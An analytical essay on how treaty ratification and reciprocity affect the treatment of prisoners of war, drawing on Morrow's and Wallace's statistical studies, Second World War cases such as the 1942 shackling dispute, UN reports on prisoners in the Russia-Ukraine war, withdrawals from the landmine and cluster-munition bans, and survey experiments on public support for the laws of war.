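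Morrow's main model estimates that a democracy responds least to enemy violations when it alone has ratified the relevant treaty, which separately supports part of his argument. The draft's figures for the size of this effect are uncertain. A democracy in this position plausibly retaliates less, but there is very little evidence that its restraint makes the enemy behave worse.

### Democracies and prisoners

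Wallace rated prisoner abuse as low, medium or high, counting only abuse that the authorities ordered or allowed. With other factors at their average values, a democracy was less than half as likely as an autocracy to commit the worst level of abuse. But about a quarter of democracies treated prisoners fairly brutally, and just under a quarter of autocracies treated them fairly well.

He also estimated how much less likely democracies were than other states to commit the worst abuse in particular situations:

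| Situation | Difference in the chance of the worst abuse | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides held prisoners | 19 percentage points lower | Yes |
| The democracy had ratified the relevant treaty | 24 points lower | Yes |
| The other side started the war | 23 points lower | Yes |
| The democracy started the war | 11 points lower | No |
| War of attrition | 34 points lower | No |
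| War after 1949 | 23 points lower | No |

The result for wars in which both sides held prisoners supports Wallace's argument about retaliation. Yet democracies were also 18 percentage points less likely to commit the worst abuse when the enemy was already abusing prisoners. They may have feared further escalation, or norms may have restrained them, but the estimates don't show which explanation is right.

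The result for wars of attrition runs counter to Downes's argument about civilians, but it is too imprecise to be strong evidence against it. None of the models that include these special situations fits the data significantly better than Wallace's main model, so the overall difference between democracies and autocracies is more reliable than the differences between situations.

### Why the findings disagree

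The most plausible explanation is that a democracy risks more retaliation when it abuses prisoners than when it abuses civilians. Wallace notes that democracies tend to fight more of their wars on foreign soil, which makes it hard for the enemy to reach their civilians. The enemy can still capture their soldiers, so a government that abuses prisoners puts its own captured troops at risk.

Such differences are a problem for Morrow's main model, which estimates the effects of democracy across all eight issue areas together. If democracies treat prisoners better than autocracies do but bomb more, a single estimate partly reflects how many cases of each issue the data contain. Wallace warns against combining issues without first allowing for such differences.

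Different definitions of democracy could also contribute to the disagreement. Wallace counts a state as a democracy if it scored at least 7 before the war on Polity, an academic index that runs from −10 to 10. Valentino and colleagues used the scores themselves, which had a median of −4.2. If only full democracies show restraint, this second approach could hide it, because it treats a rise from −9 to −5 the same as a rise from 5 to 9. But Wallace's results changed little when he tried other cut-offs and measures, so the definition is probably not the main reason.

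In Morrow's data, the 1974 war between Turkey and Cyprus is the only one in which democracies fought each other, so nearly all the evidence on how democracies fight comes from wars against autocracies. Autocracies fought both democracies and other autocracies. A simple comparison of the two groups' records therefore partly reflects the enemies they faced.

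## Prisoners of war in the World Wars and in later statistics

Comparing democracies with autocracies partly means comparing the enemies they fought. Germany's prison camps in the Second World War allow a comparison within one government, which held soldiers from two very different enemies at the same time. According to figures Chilton takes from Morrow's 2014 book, about 100,000 soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, or 4 per cent of those held, compared with more than 3 million Soviet prisoners, or 57 per cent.

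Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, had already collected death rates for most of the main captors. The last column of the table below shows which states had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war.

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died in captivity | Ratified the 1929 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | Around 60% | Germany only |
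| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% | Germany only |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% | The Allies only |
| Japanese | Soviet Union | 10% | Neither |
| Japanese | United States | Relatively low, mainly suicides | United States only |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% | Both |
| German | United States and Commonwealth | Under 1% | Both |

Few prisoners died where both sides had ratified, as Morrow's theory predicts. However, the United States also kept its Japanese prisoners alive, although Japan had not ratified. The death rates leave out men killed while trying to surrender.

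### Why Germany treated Soviet prisoners differently

In Chilton's summary of Morrow's explanation, the Western powers had shown by ratifying the convention that they would treat prisoners humanely, and Germany reciprocated, but the Soviet Union had given no such sign. Its refusal to ratify did not necessarily mean it planned to abuse prisoners. Morrow says the Soviet government refused because the convention let captors treat officers and ordinary soldiers differently.

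Germany also decided on some of the killing before the Soviet Union held any German prisoners of war. The Commissar Order, which told German troops to execute captured Soviet political officers, dates from 6 June 1941, sixteen days before the invasion. The order therefore cannot have been retaliation, though it is consistent with Morrow's broader argument that a government sees no point in restraint if it expects none from its enemy.

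A Soviet offer provides a better test of that argument. In July 1941 the Soviet government told Germany, through neutral Sweden, that it would observe the 1907 Hague rules if Germany did the same, but Germany refused. If uncertainty about Soviet intentions had been the main obstacle, German leaders would have had good reason to explore the offer, since it might have protected their own captured men.

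Germany may have doubted that the Soviet offer was sincere. As Morrow notes, Stalin's Order 270 of August 1941 declared that any Soviet soldier who surrendered was a traitor and could be executed on his return. A government that threatened its own captured soldiers had little obvious reason to make concessions for them. Germany also expected to win within months, and in the repeated game, a side that expects few further rounds has little to fear from retaliation.

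International law protected Soviet prisoners even though Germany owed them nothing under the 1929 prisoners convention. Both states belonged to the 1929 convention on wounded and sick soldiers, and customary law protected all captives. In September 1941 Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected to the rules for Soviet prisoners, arguing that general principles of international law still applied. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the armed forces high command, dismissed the objection because the war was meant to destroy an ideology. The Nuremberg tribunal later held that Canaris had stated the law correctly.

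Keitel's answer suggests that Soviet non-ratification was more an excuse than a motive. Nazi leaders regarded the Soviet Union as a racial and political enemy and wanted its land. Morrow himself cites Nazi racism in Eastern Europe as an example of how racial attitudes affect prisoner policy. His 2014 book treats culture as a complement to law in explaining how states treated prisoners.

Germany's earlier campaign against Poland partly separates the effect of ratification from that of ideology, because Poland had ratified the 1929 convention. Wallace nevertheless describes German treatment of prisoners during the 1939 invasion as brutal. He attributes this to one-sided fighting, which left Germany with little fear of reprisals. Racial hostility could also explain it, but ratification by both states was clearly not enough to ensure humane treatment.

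The Western figures are also hard to explain by retaliation alone. If 100,000 deaths were 4 per cent of the total, Germany held about 2.5 million Western prisoners. A newspaper report from October 1942 in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, put the number of British prisoners in Germany at only 90,000. Most of the 2.5 million must therefore have come from countries Germany had already defeated, above all France. France could do little to retaliate after June 1940, yet most of its captured soldiers survived. Germany may have kept them alive out of respect for the treaty, because it needed their labour, or because its leaders did not despise the French as they despised the Soviets.

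Soviet ratification might have saved some lives, for instance by giving officers like Canaris a stronger argument, but it very probably would not have brought the death rate among Soviet prisoners anywhere near 4 per cent.

The end of the war in the West supports the retaliation explanation better. Wallace notes that the Allies treated German prisoners worse once Germany could no longer retaliate, although they also struggled to supply so many captives. History News Network describes American guards keeping prisoners caged outdoors for weeks in a cold, wet spring, with little medical care. Still, only about 1 per cent of these prisoners died, so something besides fear for captured Americans was restraining the United States.

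### The shackling dispute of 1942 and 1943

Britain and Germany responded directly to each other's treatment of prisoners in one dispute that began with a raid. On 19 August 1942, a largely Canadian force attacked the French port of Dieppe. The raiders had orders to tie captives' thumbs behind their backs and loop the cord around their necks to stop them from destroying evidence, as a gunner recalled in Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind*. The raid failed, and Germany captured 1,946 Canadians and found the orders.

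The two sides disagreed about what the raiders had done. In the British account, given in Papers Past's *Reprisals on Prisoners of War*, the order was unauthorised, commanders cancelled it, and nobody could find a case of its use. But German witnesses testified that the raiders had tied up many men, according to a passage by the historian Alfred de Zayas in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners*.

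A second raid, on the Channel island of Sark, made matters worse. British troops linked prisoners' hands to their captors on the way to the boats, and by their own account shot four who tried to escape. According to the German reply in the Evening Star's *Manacling of Prisoners* (1942), two of the four survived.

On 8 October German guards at four camps tied the hands of prisoners captured at Dieppe and some others, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*. Germany announced that it had shackled 1,376 men and, *Time* magazine reported, threatened to shackle three times as many if Britain retaliated.

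Britain retaliated against an equal number of prisoners. Canada prepared to shackle 1,376 Germans (107 officers and 1,269 men) unless Germany unshackled its captives by noon on 10 October. Press cuttings in the IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains* (1942) show that Britain also offered, through Switzerland, to unshackle its prisoners if Germany did the same. Germany did not immediately reply, and the shackling in Canada went ahead.

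Accounts differ on how many prisoners Germany eventually shackled, but Red Cross reports reaching Ottawa by late November indicated that the number was no longer rising, according to the Pahiatua Herald's *Shackling of Prisoners* (1942). Guards at the Bowmanville camp in Canada had put down a prisoner revolt without killing anyone. Legion Magazine also repeats stories of Canadian guards who loosened restraints or pretended to drop the keys.

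Vance (1995) recounts in *Men in Manacles* that the Canadian government, with about 1,900 of its men in German hands from Dieppe alone, eventually persuaded Britain to stop shackling German prisoners. The Allies ended the practice on 12 December 1942.

Germany did not follow for another eleven months. By August 1943 Hitler seemed to be the only person who still needed persuading to end the shackling, according to NZETC's *Prisoners of War*, part of New Zealand's official war history. A Red Cross negotiator then obtained an assurance that shackling would stop on 22 November, even if the order formally remained. British officials kept publicity to a minimum because Germany had warned that "malicious comment" in the press could harm British prisoners. Many camps had already stopped shackling prisoners, or merely left a pile of shackles in their quarters.

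Britain put up with a fairly minor violation and kept negotiating, whereas under strict tit-for-tat it would have resumed shackling when Germany failed to stop. Its restraint resembles the forgiving strategy that limits the damage from errors, and Morrow's advice to ignore small breaches and respond only to large ones. Morrow also expected punishments to be irregular and out of proportion, which fits the German threat to triple the numbers but not the carefully matched British response.

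The 1929 convention had mixed success in this dispute. Both sides broke its ban on reprisals against prisoners, but they could negotiate through neutral Switzerland and the Red Cross. Each side held thousands of the other's soldiers, and Wallace argues that fear of retaliation kept both governments from more violent abuse. He cites Churchill's worry that British mistreatment could set off a "general countermassacre of prisoners". That fear could have restrained them without a treaty, so the dispute is better evidence that reciprocity limits abuse than that ratification does.

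### Why surrender is hard to regulate

The men in the shackling dispute were already in camps, but Morrow says that a soldier runs the greatest risk between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area behind the lines. Neutral delegates cannot inspect what happens during a firefight. Even in disciplined armies, soldiers sometimes kill men who are giving up, because they want revenge, are under extreme stress, or do not want to guard them. Some soldiers also pretend to surrender so that they can attack.

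Armies can disagree about what counts as a fair surrender. German military law forbade soldiers to surrender before they had used all their ammunition. Americans who had just advanced under fire saw a German who raised his hands at the last moment as someone who had tried to kill them for as long as he safely could. German soldiers often killed American captives who carried German items, assuming the captives had taken them from Germans they had killed.

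Killing prisoners can make enemy soldiers less likely to surrender. Rumours of mistreatment spread quickly through an army, and soldiers who expect to die in captivity fight on in hopeless positions. Their attackers then suffer more losses and become less willing to take prisoners. One German soldier who had watched the SS massacre nearly 300 Soviet prisoners said, "It was already clear to us that it would have repercussions."

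Good treatment can therefore save a captor's own soldiers by persuading enemy troops to surrender and by protecting its men in enemy hands. For example, American courts convicted German prisoners who had murdered fellow captives for disloyalty to the Nazi regime, but the United States delayed the executions until after the war. Morrow adds that citizens are more willing to serve in a conscript army if they believe their government will try to protect them. Decent treatment also makes captives more productive. German mine managers got so little work out of starving Soviet prisoners that the authorities had to feed and house them better and limit their hours.

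Some governments may want their soldiers to fear capture, because frightened men fight harder. Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had army policies that encouraged troops to kill surrendering enemies and punished their own men for surrendering. A government with this aim loses little when the enemy retaliates against its captured soldiers, because retaliation confirms what it has told its troops. The threat of retaliation that usually sustains reciprocity therefore does little to deter it. The simple repeated game omits this possibility because it assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual violation.

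### Japan and the Pacific

Japan had signed the 1929 convention without ratifying it, and its 1942 promise to apply the convention with changes did little to protect prisoners. The encyclopedia entry *Prisoners of War* estimates that 7,000 to 10,000 of about 78,000 American and Filipino captives died or were killed on the Bataan Death March of April 1942. Australian Book Review's *War without mercy* reports that Japan captured more than 22,000 Australians, of whom about 8,000 died.

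Japan also kept the Red Cross away from the men it captured in the first months of the Pacific war. Allied governments took months, and in some cases years, to learn how Japan was treating the prisoners. Such a delay weakens any threat of retaliation. The United States could not reliably protect its men even from its own forces, and its submarines sank Japanese ships carrying American prisoners.

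The traditional explanation for Japan's conduct in the Second World War is a military code that left soldiers with no respect for an enemy who surrendered. Japanese training manuals warned that soldiers taken prisoner would face the death penalty, and families were to regard them as dead. Yet in the war of 1904–05, Japan and Russia treated each other's prisoners fairly humanely, although both were autocracies with very different cultures. Japan also treated its prisoners well in the First World War. Morrow objects that culture changes too slowly to explain such shifts in policy. But a military leadership can change what it teaches recruits within a generation, so the doctrine of the 1930s and 1940s could still have mattered even if it was not timeless.

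The change in Japan's treatment of prisoners is consistent with its record of ratification. Japan and Russia had both ratified the Hague convention of 1899, but Japan did not ratify the fuller Geneva Convention of 1929. That decision may have resulted from the same doctrine that later made Japanese captors so cruel. In that case, Japan's enemies could have used its refusal to ratify to predict the abuse, but the refusal did not cause it.

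American conduct was better in the camps than on the battlefield. The government followed the convention in treating the few Japanese prisoners it held, although no treaty required it to. In combat, brutality was widespread among American soldiers and Marines, although official policy did not encourage it, and Allied troops were less willing to take prisoners than in Europe. Many Japanese soldiers refused to surrender, and some used surrender as a trick, which gave the Americans a practical reason to distrust them. Racial hatred, which the historian John Dower emphasizes, also contributed to the brutality and the reluctance to take prisoners. The United States later made an organised effort to encourage surrenders through good treatment, so its commanders evidently thought that Japanese soldiers' expectations could still change.

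### Wallace's data on prisoner abuse

Case histories cannot show whether these influences were typical. In *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* (2012), Wallace examines 79 interstate wars from 1898 to 2003, counting separate confrontations within several large wars as wars of their own. Each record is a rating of one state's treatment of one enemy's captured soldiers. He excludes states that had no independent prisoner policy, such as the junior members of the American-led coalition in Korea. He also excludes states that took no prisoners, such as Belgium in the Second World War, because they had no opportunity to mistreat any.

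Wallace rates six kinds of abuse as low, medium or high: execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced conscription, hard labour, and poor food and housing. A state's overall rating is its worst score on any of the six, so a captor that ran decent camps but systematically executed prisoners is rated high. Wallace rates British treatment of Argentine prisoners in 1982 as low, American treatment of North Korean and Chinese prisoners as medium, and Japanese treatment of Allied prisoners in the Second World War as high.

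He could not rate 5 per cent of cases. When research assistants rated cases independently from the same sources, they agreed with the original ratings about 70 per cent of the time, which is moderate agreement for a scale with only three grades.

With every factor at its average, the estimated chance of the worst abuse is 31 per cent. Wallace then changes one factor at a time:

| Factor | Chance of the worst abuse | Statistically significant? |
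|---|---|---|
| Captor wants to annex territory | About three times as high | Yes |
| War of attrition | About twice as high | Yes |
| Enemy's abuse rises from medium to high | More than twice as high | Yes |
| War began after 1949 | 44% higher | Yes |
| Both sides hold prisoners | Roughly half as high | No, but close to the 10% level |
| The two sides come from different cultures | Somewhat higher | No |

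The strongest influences on the abuse of prisoners are thus much the same as those found in research on the killing of civilians. Wallace argues that a state in a war of attrition abuses prisoners to coerce the enemy or to extract labour. It can also save a lot of money by neglecting them. During part of the First World War, Austria-Hungary spent more on its 1.8 million prisoners than on explosives. Wallace told Rutgers in an interview that prisoners on the Western Front were treated gradually worse as hopes of a breakthrough faded.

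A state that wants the enemy army to surrender has reason to make captivity attractive, but a conqueror may want to kill prisoners because trained soldiers of military age could lead a later revolt. In 1940 the Soviet Union executed more than 20,000 Polish captives, many of them officers, in the Katyn massacre, to which Wallace (2015) devotes a chapter of *Life and death in captivity*. Other ambitious aims, such as regime change or unconditional surrender, had no significant effect on the treatment of prisoners.

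The evidence on treaties is weaker. Joint ratification is associated with less abuse, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and ratification by one side alone is associated with slightly more abuse. The joint estimate excludes the separate effects of each side's ratification, which point toward more abuse, so the net benefit of a treaty both sides have joined is smaller than that estimate alone suggests. Wallace's results therefore match Morrow's on the direction of the effect but add little certainty about its size.

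Wallace warns that other changes over time could explain the increase after 1949, so it does not mean that the Geneva Conventions made captors crueller. Near-universal ratification of the Conventions also makes it hard to separate their effect from that of the period.

Wallace's result for the enemy's conduct is consistent with reciprocity. Unlike Morrow, however, he did not use an instrumental variable, so his estimate may exaggerate how strongly each side responds to the other. He did adjust his margins of error because records from the same war are not independent, an adjustment missing from Morrow's 2009 tables.

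The histories give the order of events, which a single rating for a whole war leaves out. They show that Germany was the first to shackle prisoners in camps, after a British raiding party had bound captives on Sark, and that the Commissar Order was issued before Germany and the Soviet Union were at war. They also describe battlefield killings in the Pacific, many of which Wallace's measure omits because he counts only abuse that the authorities ordered or tolerated.

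Neither kind of evidence can isolate the effect of the treaty on Germany's Eastern Front, because the Soviet Union's failure to ratify it, Nazi ideology and Germany's plan to annex territory all gave reason to expect abuse. Wallace's model can use other wars to estimate the effect of annexation, but its measure of culture records only whether the two sides belonged to different civilisations, so it rates Germany and the Soviet Union in 1941 as no more hostile than Russia and Japan in 1904.

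## The Russia-Ukraine war and treaty withdrawals near Russia

Russia and Ukraine have the same treaty obligations toward each other's prisoners, unlike Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine both ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions in 1954, and those commitments passed to Russia and Ukraine. Both are also parties to Additional Protocol I. Under Common Article 2, the conventions apply even though Russia has not declared war on Ukraine. If joint ratification works as Morrow expects, prisoners should fare better in this war than in most, and the two sides should treat them similarly.

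### What prisoners told UN monitors

The fullest evidence comes from OHCHR, the UN human rights office, whose monitors interview captured soldiers from both armies. The figures below are from its *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026), which covers June to November 2025.

| | Ukrainians held by Russia | Russians and others held by Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners interviewed | 187 | 137 |
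| Reported torture or ill-treatment | 185 (99%) | 77 (56%) |
| Where it happened | Throughout captivity, including established prisons | Mostly during interrogation, transfer and transit |
| Sexual violence against prisoners, cases documented in the period | 141 | 7 |
| Executions documented since February 2022 | 96 | 30 |

The executions include the killing of soldiers who were too badly wounded to fight, as well as of prisoners.

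Ukrainian prisoners described electric shocks, suffocation, dog attacks and constant hunger. At least 119 of them said the abuse continued into 2025. Russian prisoners mostly described blows with fists or plastic sticks. By August 2026, UN monitors had interviewed 816 Russians and 57 foreigners from the Russian forces, and about half reported ill-treatment, according to Euronews' *More than 16,000 civilians detained by Russia in its invasion of Ukraine* (2026). The monitors found that conditions in Ukraine's official camps generally complied with the law and had improved since 2022. A UN official quoted in Arab News' *Ukrainian prisoners recount torture, sexual abuse while in Russian detention* described Ukraine's abuses as "on a fundamentally different scale" from Russia's.

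But some of Ukraine's violations continued long after capture, in detention sites that someone in authority must have kept running. OHCHR heard from men who had been held for up to seven months in an unofficial facility in the Mykolaiv region, where guards sometimes beat prisoners as a group, and from others held for up to a year at another unidentified site.

The number of executions that the UN attributes to Russian forces has since risen to 129, according to OHCHR's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (2026). At least 16 took place between mid-November 2025 and January 2026. Ukraine's parliamentary human rights commissioner gave a much higher total of 337 by the end of 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ombudsman* (2026). OHCHR includes a case only when verified information gives reasonable grounds to believe it, so its figure is better read as a minimum than as a total.

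Neither state has a convincing record of investigating its own side. Ukrainian prosecutors opened a case on torture at an unofficial site in the Donetsk region in 2024 but had identified no suspects when OHCHR reported. Medical staff in Ukraine's official camps did not ask new arrivals how they had been injured, although Ukrainian procedures require such injuries to be reported. Through interviews, OHCHR identified 31 prison staff on the Russian side, some of them senior, who had taken a direct part in abuse. According to Mariana Katzarova, the UN Special Rapporteur on Russia, torturers go unpunished and torture can even help their careers (Stanovych 2026, *Russia tries Ukrainian prisoners in its courts as terrorists*). Russia denies the allegations and says its forces comply with the law.

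### Limits of the evidence

The Third Geneva Convention entitles Red Cross delegates to visit every place where a state holds prisoners and to talk to the prisoners without witnesses. The ICRC has visited some prisoners on both sides, but it has repeatedly said it cannot reach all of them. Ukrainian officials accuse Russia of holding captives incommunicado. In practice, independent monitors also cannot visit Ukraine's unofficial transit sites.

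OHCHR can enter Ukrainian camps, but Russia has not granted it access to occupied territory, so it interviews Ukrainians after their release and Russians while Ukraine still holds them. A Russian prisoner may keep quiet because his guards will still be there when the monitors leave. Most of the released Ukrainians had spent more than two years in captivity, which gave them more time to experience abuse at least once. Both governments also influence who is released, and prisoners who died cannot be interviewed, so the released Ukrainians are not a random sample.

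These differences make it unwise to compare 99 per cent and 56 per cent as if they came from one survey. But the differences probably do not explain the whole contrast, because the accounts also differ in how severe the abuse was and where it took place. All but two of the 187 Ukrainians reported abuse, which would be hard to reconcile with good treatment in most Russian prisons even if the sample were fairly unrepresentative.

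### Whether the two sides' conduct has moved together

Abuse of prisoners was already widespread on both sides in the first year of the war. UN News' *Ukrainian and Russian POWs tortured and ill-treated* (2022) reports interviews with 159 prisoners held by Russia and 175 held by Ukraine, and people in both groups described torture. The vast majority of the executions that OHCHR attributes to Ukrainian forces took place in 2022 and early 2023, but Russian forces continued to kill captives. Ukrinform's *UN reports mounting civilian casualties in Ukraine due to Russian aggression* cites credible reports of at least 35 executions between December 2024 and May 2025.

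The two sides' treatment of prisoners shows a faint parallel. OHCHR's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) reports that Ukraine's official camps have improved since 2022, and that several released Ukrainians said Russian treatment had gradually improved since late 2024. The Russian improvement was uneven. One group arrived at a penal colony in the Donetsk region in June 2024 without violence, but guards beat later arrivals until October, reportedly stopping only after a prisoner had died. These accounts do not link the changes to Ukraine's conduct at the time.

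The two sides' conduct is therefore unequal, but the inequality is less unusual than it looks. Under Morrow and Jo's rules, Russia's treatment of prisoners would probably count as noncompliance. Ukraine's would probably count as low compliance if a coder judged its major violations common, or high compliance if infrequent. Most sides that faced a noncompliant enemy in Morrow's data fall into one of those two levels. The four-level scale also hides much of the difference between Russia and Ukraine, because beatings in transit and systematic torture can be only one level apart.

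Joint ratification of the Geneva Conventions clearly did not make Russia comply with them. Ukraine may also have learned little from it about whether Russia would comply, because the Soviet government had ratified the conventions almost seventy years before the invasion. In 2019 Russia withdrew its acceptance of the international fact-finding commission that Protocol I provides for, which was arguably a better signal.

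Other findings predict Russia's conduct better. Wallace found far more abuse by captors who wanted to annex territory and by those in wars of attrition, and Russia is in both situations. Ukraine has practical reasons for restraint. Since 2022 it has run a hotline through which Russian soldiers can arrange to surrender, and reports of torture would discourage them from using it. Ukraine also relies on Western governments for weapons, which gives them influence resembling the pressure from allies that Appel and Prorok describe. But treaty membership cannot explain the contrast between Russia and Ukraine, because Russia's partners have ratified the Geneva Conventions too. The contrast depends on whether a partner is willing to make its help conditional on how prisoners are treated.

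### Why prisoner exchanges keep working

The two governments kept exchanging prisoners while abuse continued. By late June 2026, 9,606 Ukrainian citizens, both soldiers and civilians, had returned home, according to Radio Svoboda's Ukrainian-language report *Зеленський*. On 23 October each side returned another 270 people. The Kyiv Independent's *270 Ukrainian POWs return home in latest swap with Russia* (2026) counts this as the eleventh reported exchange of the year.

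Russia and Ukraine usually exchange equal numbers of prisoners. In May 2025, after talks in Istanbul, each side returned 1,000 people over three days. Ukraine received 390 on the first day, 307 on the second and 303 on the third, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Large-scale' prisoner exchange agreed as 2nd day of Abu Dhabi talks concludes* (2026). Splitting an exchange into stages limits what either side can lose if the other backs out. Mediators also help. For example, the United Arab Emirates arranged an exchange in June 2026 in which each side released 160 prisoners of war, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Release 160 POWs Each* (2026).

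As in the repeated game, restraint depends on how quickly cheating is discovered. If one side fails to bring its prisoners to an exchange, the other can see this at once and keep its own, so cheating gains nothing, however little either government cares about the future. Torture in prison can stay hidden for much longer. If a round lasts a month and a victim can describe his treatment only after two years, discovery takes 24 rounds. With the payoffs used earlier, restraint then holds only if each side values the next month at least 97 per cent as much as the present one.

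But delay explains only part of the difference, because UN monitors were already reporting torture in November 2022. Ukraine has known about the abuse for years but has no good way to punish it. Torturing Russian prisoners in return would break the law, alienate Ukraine's allies and discourage Russian soldiers from surrendering. It also might not work if Russia cares little about its captured soldiers. Each government accuses the other of neglecting its own men. In August 2026 a Ukrainian diplomat complained that Russia would not discuss the return of prisoners, including Russian ones. *Russia Handed Ukraine List of 1,175 Prisoners Week Ago* (2026), from the Russian outlet Sputnik, reports that the Russian negotiator Vladimir Medinsky claimed in December that Ukraine mainly wanted members of the Azov regiment, which led the defence of Mariupol.

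A prisoner exchange benefits both governments immediately, without requiring either to trust the other or admit to any violation. It also gives captors a reason to keep prisoners alive. Some released Ukrainians told OHCHR that conditions improved between March and May 2025, which they attributed to preparations for an exchange. Others suffered violence shortly before their release, so the incentive is weak.

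Prisoner exchanges also lead states to bargain over some existing legal duties. The Third Geneva Convention requires states to repatriate seriously wounded or sick prisoners directly, without waiting for anything in return, yet Ukraine has to negotiate for the return of its own. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the Ukrainian president's office, said that Ukraine wanted the wounded, the seriously ill and the longest-held to return first, according to UNN's *It may take place in the coming days* (2026).

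Russia and Ukraine can agree on the size of a prisoner exchange and still disagree about whom to include. At talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, they agreed to what would be their largest exchange, with more than 1,000 people from each side, but by 2 December it had stalled over the lists. Medinsky said that Russia had offered 1,175 prisoners and that Ukraine had accepted only 117, according to UNN's *The Russian side accused Ukraine of delaying a large-scale exchange of prisoners* (2026). Ukraine had said a week earlier that it was working to bring back more than 1,500 people and that Russia had approved some of its candidates.

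The return of the dead follows a looser kind of reciprocity, in which each side returns the bodies it has without insisting on equal numbers. In November 2026 Russia handed over 250 bodies and received 22 in an exchange involving the Red Cross. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine and Russia exchange the remains of 272 people* (2026) attributes the imbalance to Russia's control of much of the ground where the fighting took place.

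### Leaving the bans on landmines and cluster munitions

The war has also led several of Russia's neighbours to leave treaties that Russia never joined. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans most weapons that scatter bomblets. Countries that join either treaty promise never to use the weapons it bans "under any circumstances", whatever the enemy does.

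| State | Treaty | Notified the UN | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Landmines (suspension) | July 2025 | Disputed |

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its government argued that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out weapons its enemy would use. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine convention. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. President Alexander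 Stubb defended Finland's exit by pointing out that Russia was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. Ukraine complained that the ban gave an advantage to an aggressor that had never accepted it.

Russia's absence from the landmine convention cannot be the whole reason, because Russia was already outside it when all six states joined between 2003 and 2012. Since then, they have come to see war with Russia as more likely. A one-sided ban hardly restricts a state that never expects to fight, but it limits the state's defenses once it starts planning to stop an invasion. The governments' reasoning fits the theory that states dislike being bound alone, but it does not show that one-sided ratification makes wars worse. Morrow's data also leave that uncertain.

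Unlike the gas protocol, the landmine and cluster munitions conventions forbid reservations, so a government that wants to be bound only if its enemy is also bound must withdraw. Unconditional obligations may protect civilians better while they last, but they leave a nervous government no option between full commitment and withdrawal.

Still, these governments left openly, and the five that withdrew from the landmine convention waited six months for their withdrawals to take effect. If they had thought the treaties meant nothing, they could have stayed in and broken them. The four defence ministers also promised to keep respecting humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians, and none of these states has moved to leave the Geneva Conventions. Self-interest could explain why they left some treaties and kept others, since mines can slow an invading army in a way that abusing prisoners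 cannot.

Humanitarian organisations, including the ICRC, object that mines kill children as well as soldiers and remain deadly for decades after a war. Most recorded victims are civilians, and in a defensive war many would be the defending state's own people. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, warned that withdrawals would weaken the stigma against mines and make it easier for others to use them. His concern was diffuse reciprocity, since any restraint shown in return for Norway's would come from states and armed groups elsewhere, not from Russia.

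Ukraine's case is legally harder because, under Article 20 of the landmine convention, a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but Ukraine then told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that it could not have foreseen such a war when it joined. Critics, including the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, answered that the convention has no provision for suspension, and that Article 20 would be pointless if a state could suspend the ban as soon as it had a use for mines. The law on treaty breaches does not help Ukraine either, because Russia never joined the convention and so cannot breach it.

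## Survey experiments on law, reciprocity and public support

Audience-cost theories assume that voters would turn against a democratic government for breaking the laws of war, but wartime records can't show whether voters think this way. The records also make it hard to separate a treaty's effect from differences between the states that join it and those that don't. Chilton and Tingley (2013), in *Why the Study of International Law Needs Experiments*, argue that experiments help with such problems because researchers randomly assign who receives a piece of information.

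### One design in full

In *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, Chilton describes an early version of his experiment, which asks Americans to imagine that a rebel group attacks the capital of a US ally and that the president responds with airstrikes. After their first losses, the rebels take shelter in civilians' homes, and the US military can no longer tell rebel targets from civilian ones.

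Each respondent then reads one of four continuations, chosen at random:

- nothing about law
- a statement that failing to distinguish civilians from combatants violates norms of international law
- a statement that it violates treaties the United States has signed
- a statement that it violates international norms, but that the United States has not ratified the relevant treaties

The president's decision also varies. In one version he halts the bombing, and the rebels regroup and overthrow the allied government. In the other he continues despite the civilian casualties, and the government survives. All respondents then use a seven-point scale to say whether they approve of how the president handled the situation.

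Because participants are randomly assigned to what they read, the groups should be alike on average in their politics, education and knowledge. If people who read about treaties approve less of continued bombing than people who read nothing about law, the mention of treaties is the likely cause. The third and fourth continuations help to separate the audience cost of breaking a promise from disapproval of breaking a norm. Restraint also has a downside in the scenario, since the United States loses an ally if it halts the bombing.

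### The enemy's promise and the enemy's conduct

In an experiment published in 2015, Chilton surveyed 1,813 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. This version added an argument about reciprocity. Chilton and Linos report in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* that an argument from the laws of war moved opinion 12 percentage points toward compliance. Adding a moral argument made no further difference, but adding that the other side had committed to follow the law brought the total shift to 16 points. Chilton claimed only "qualified support" for the view that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity.

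The sample size may explain his caution. The experiment needed at least four groups, so each probably had no more than about 450 people. If the shifts are differences in the share of respondents, the 95 per cent margin of error on each is at least six or seven points. The effect of law would lie between about 5 and 19 points, which is clearly above zero, but the extra four points for reciprocity could be due to chance.

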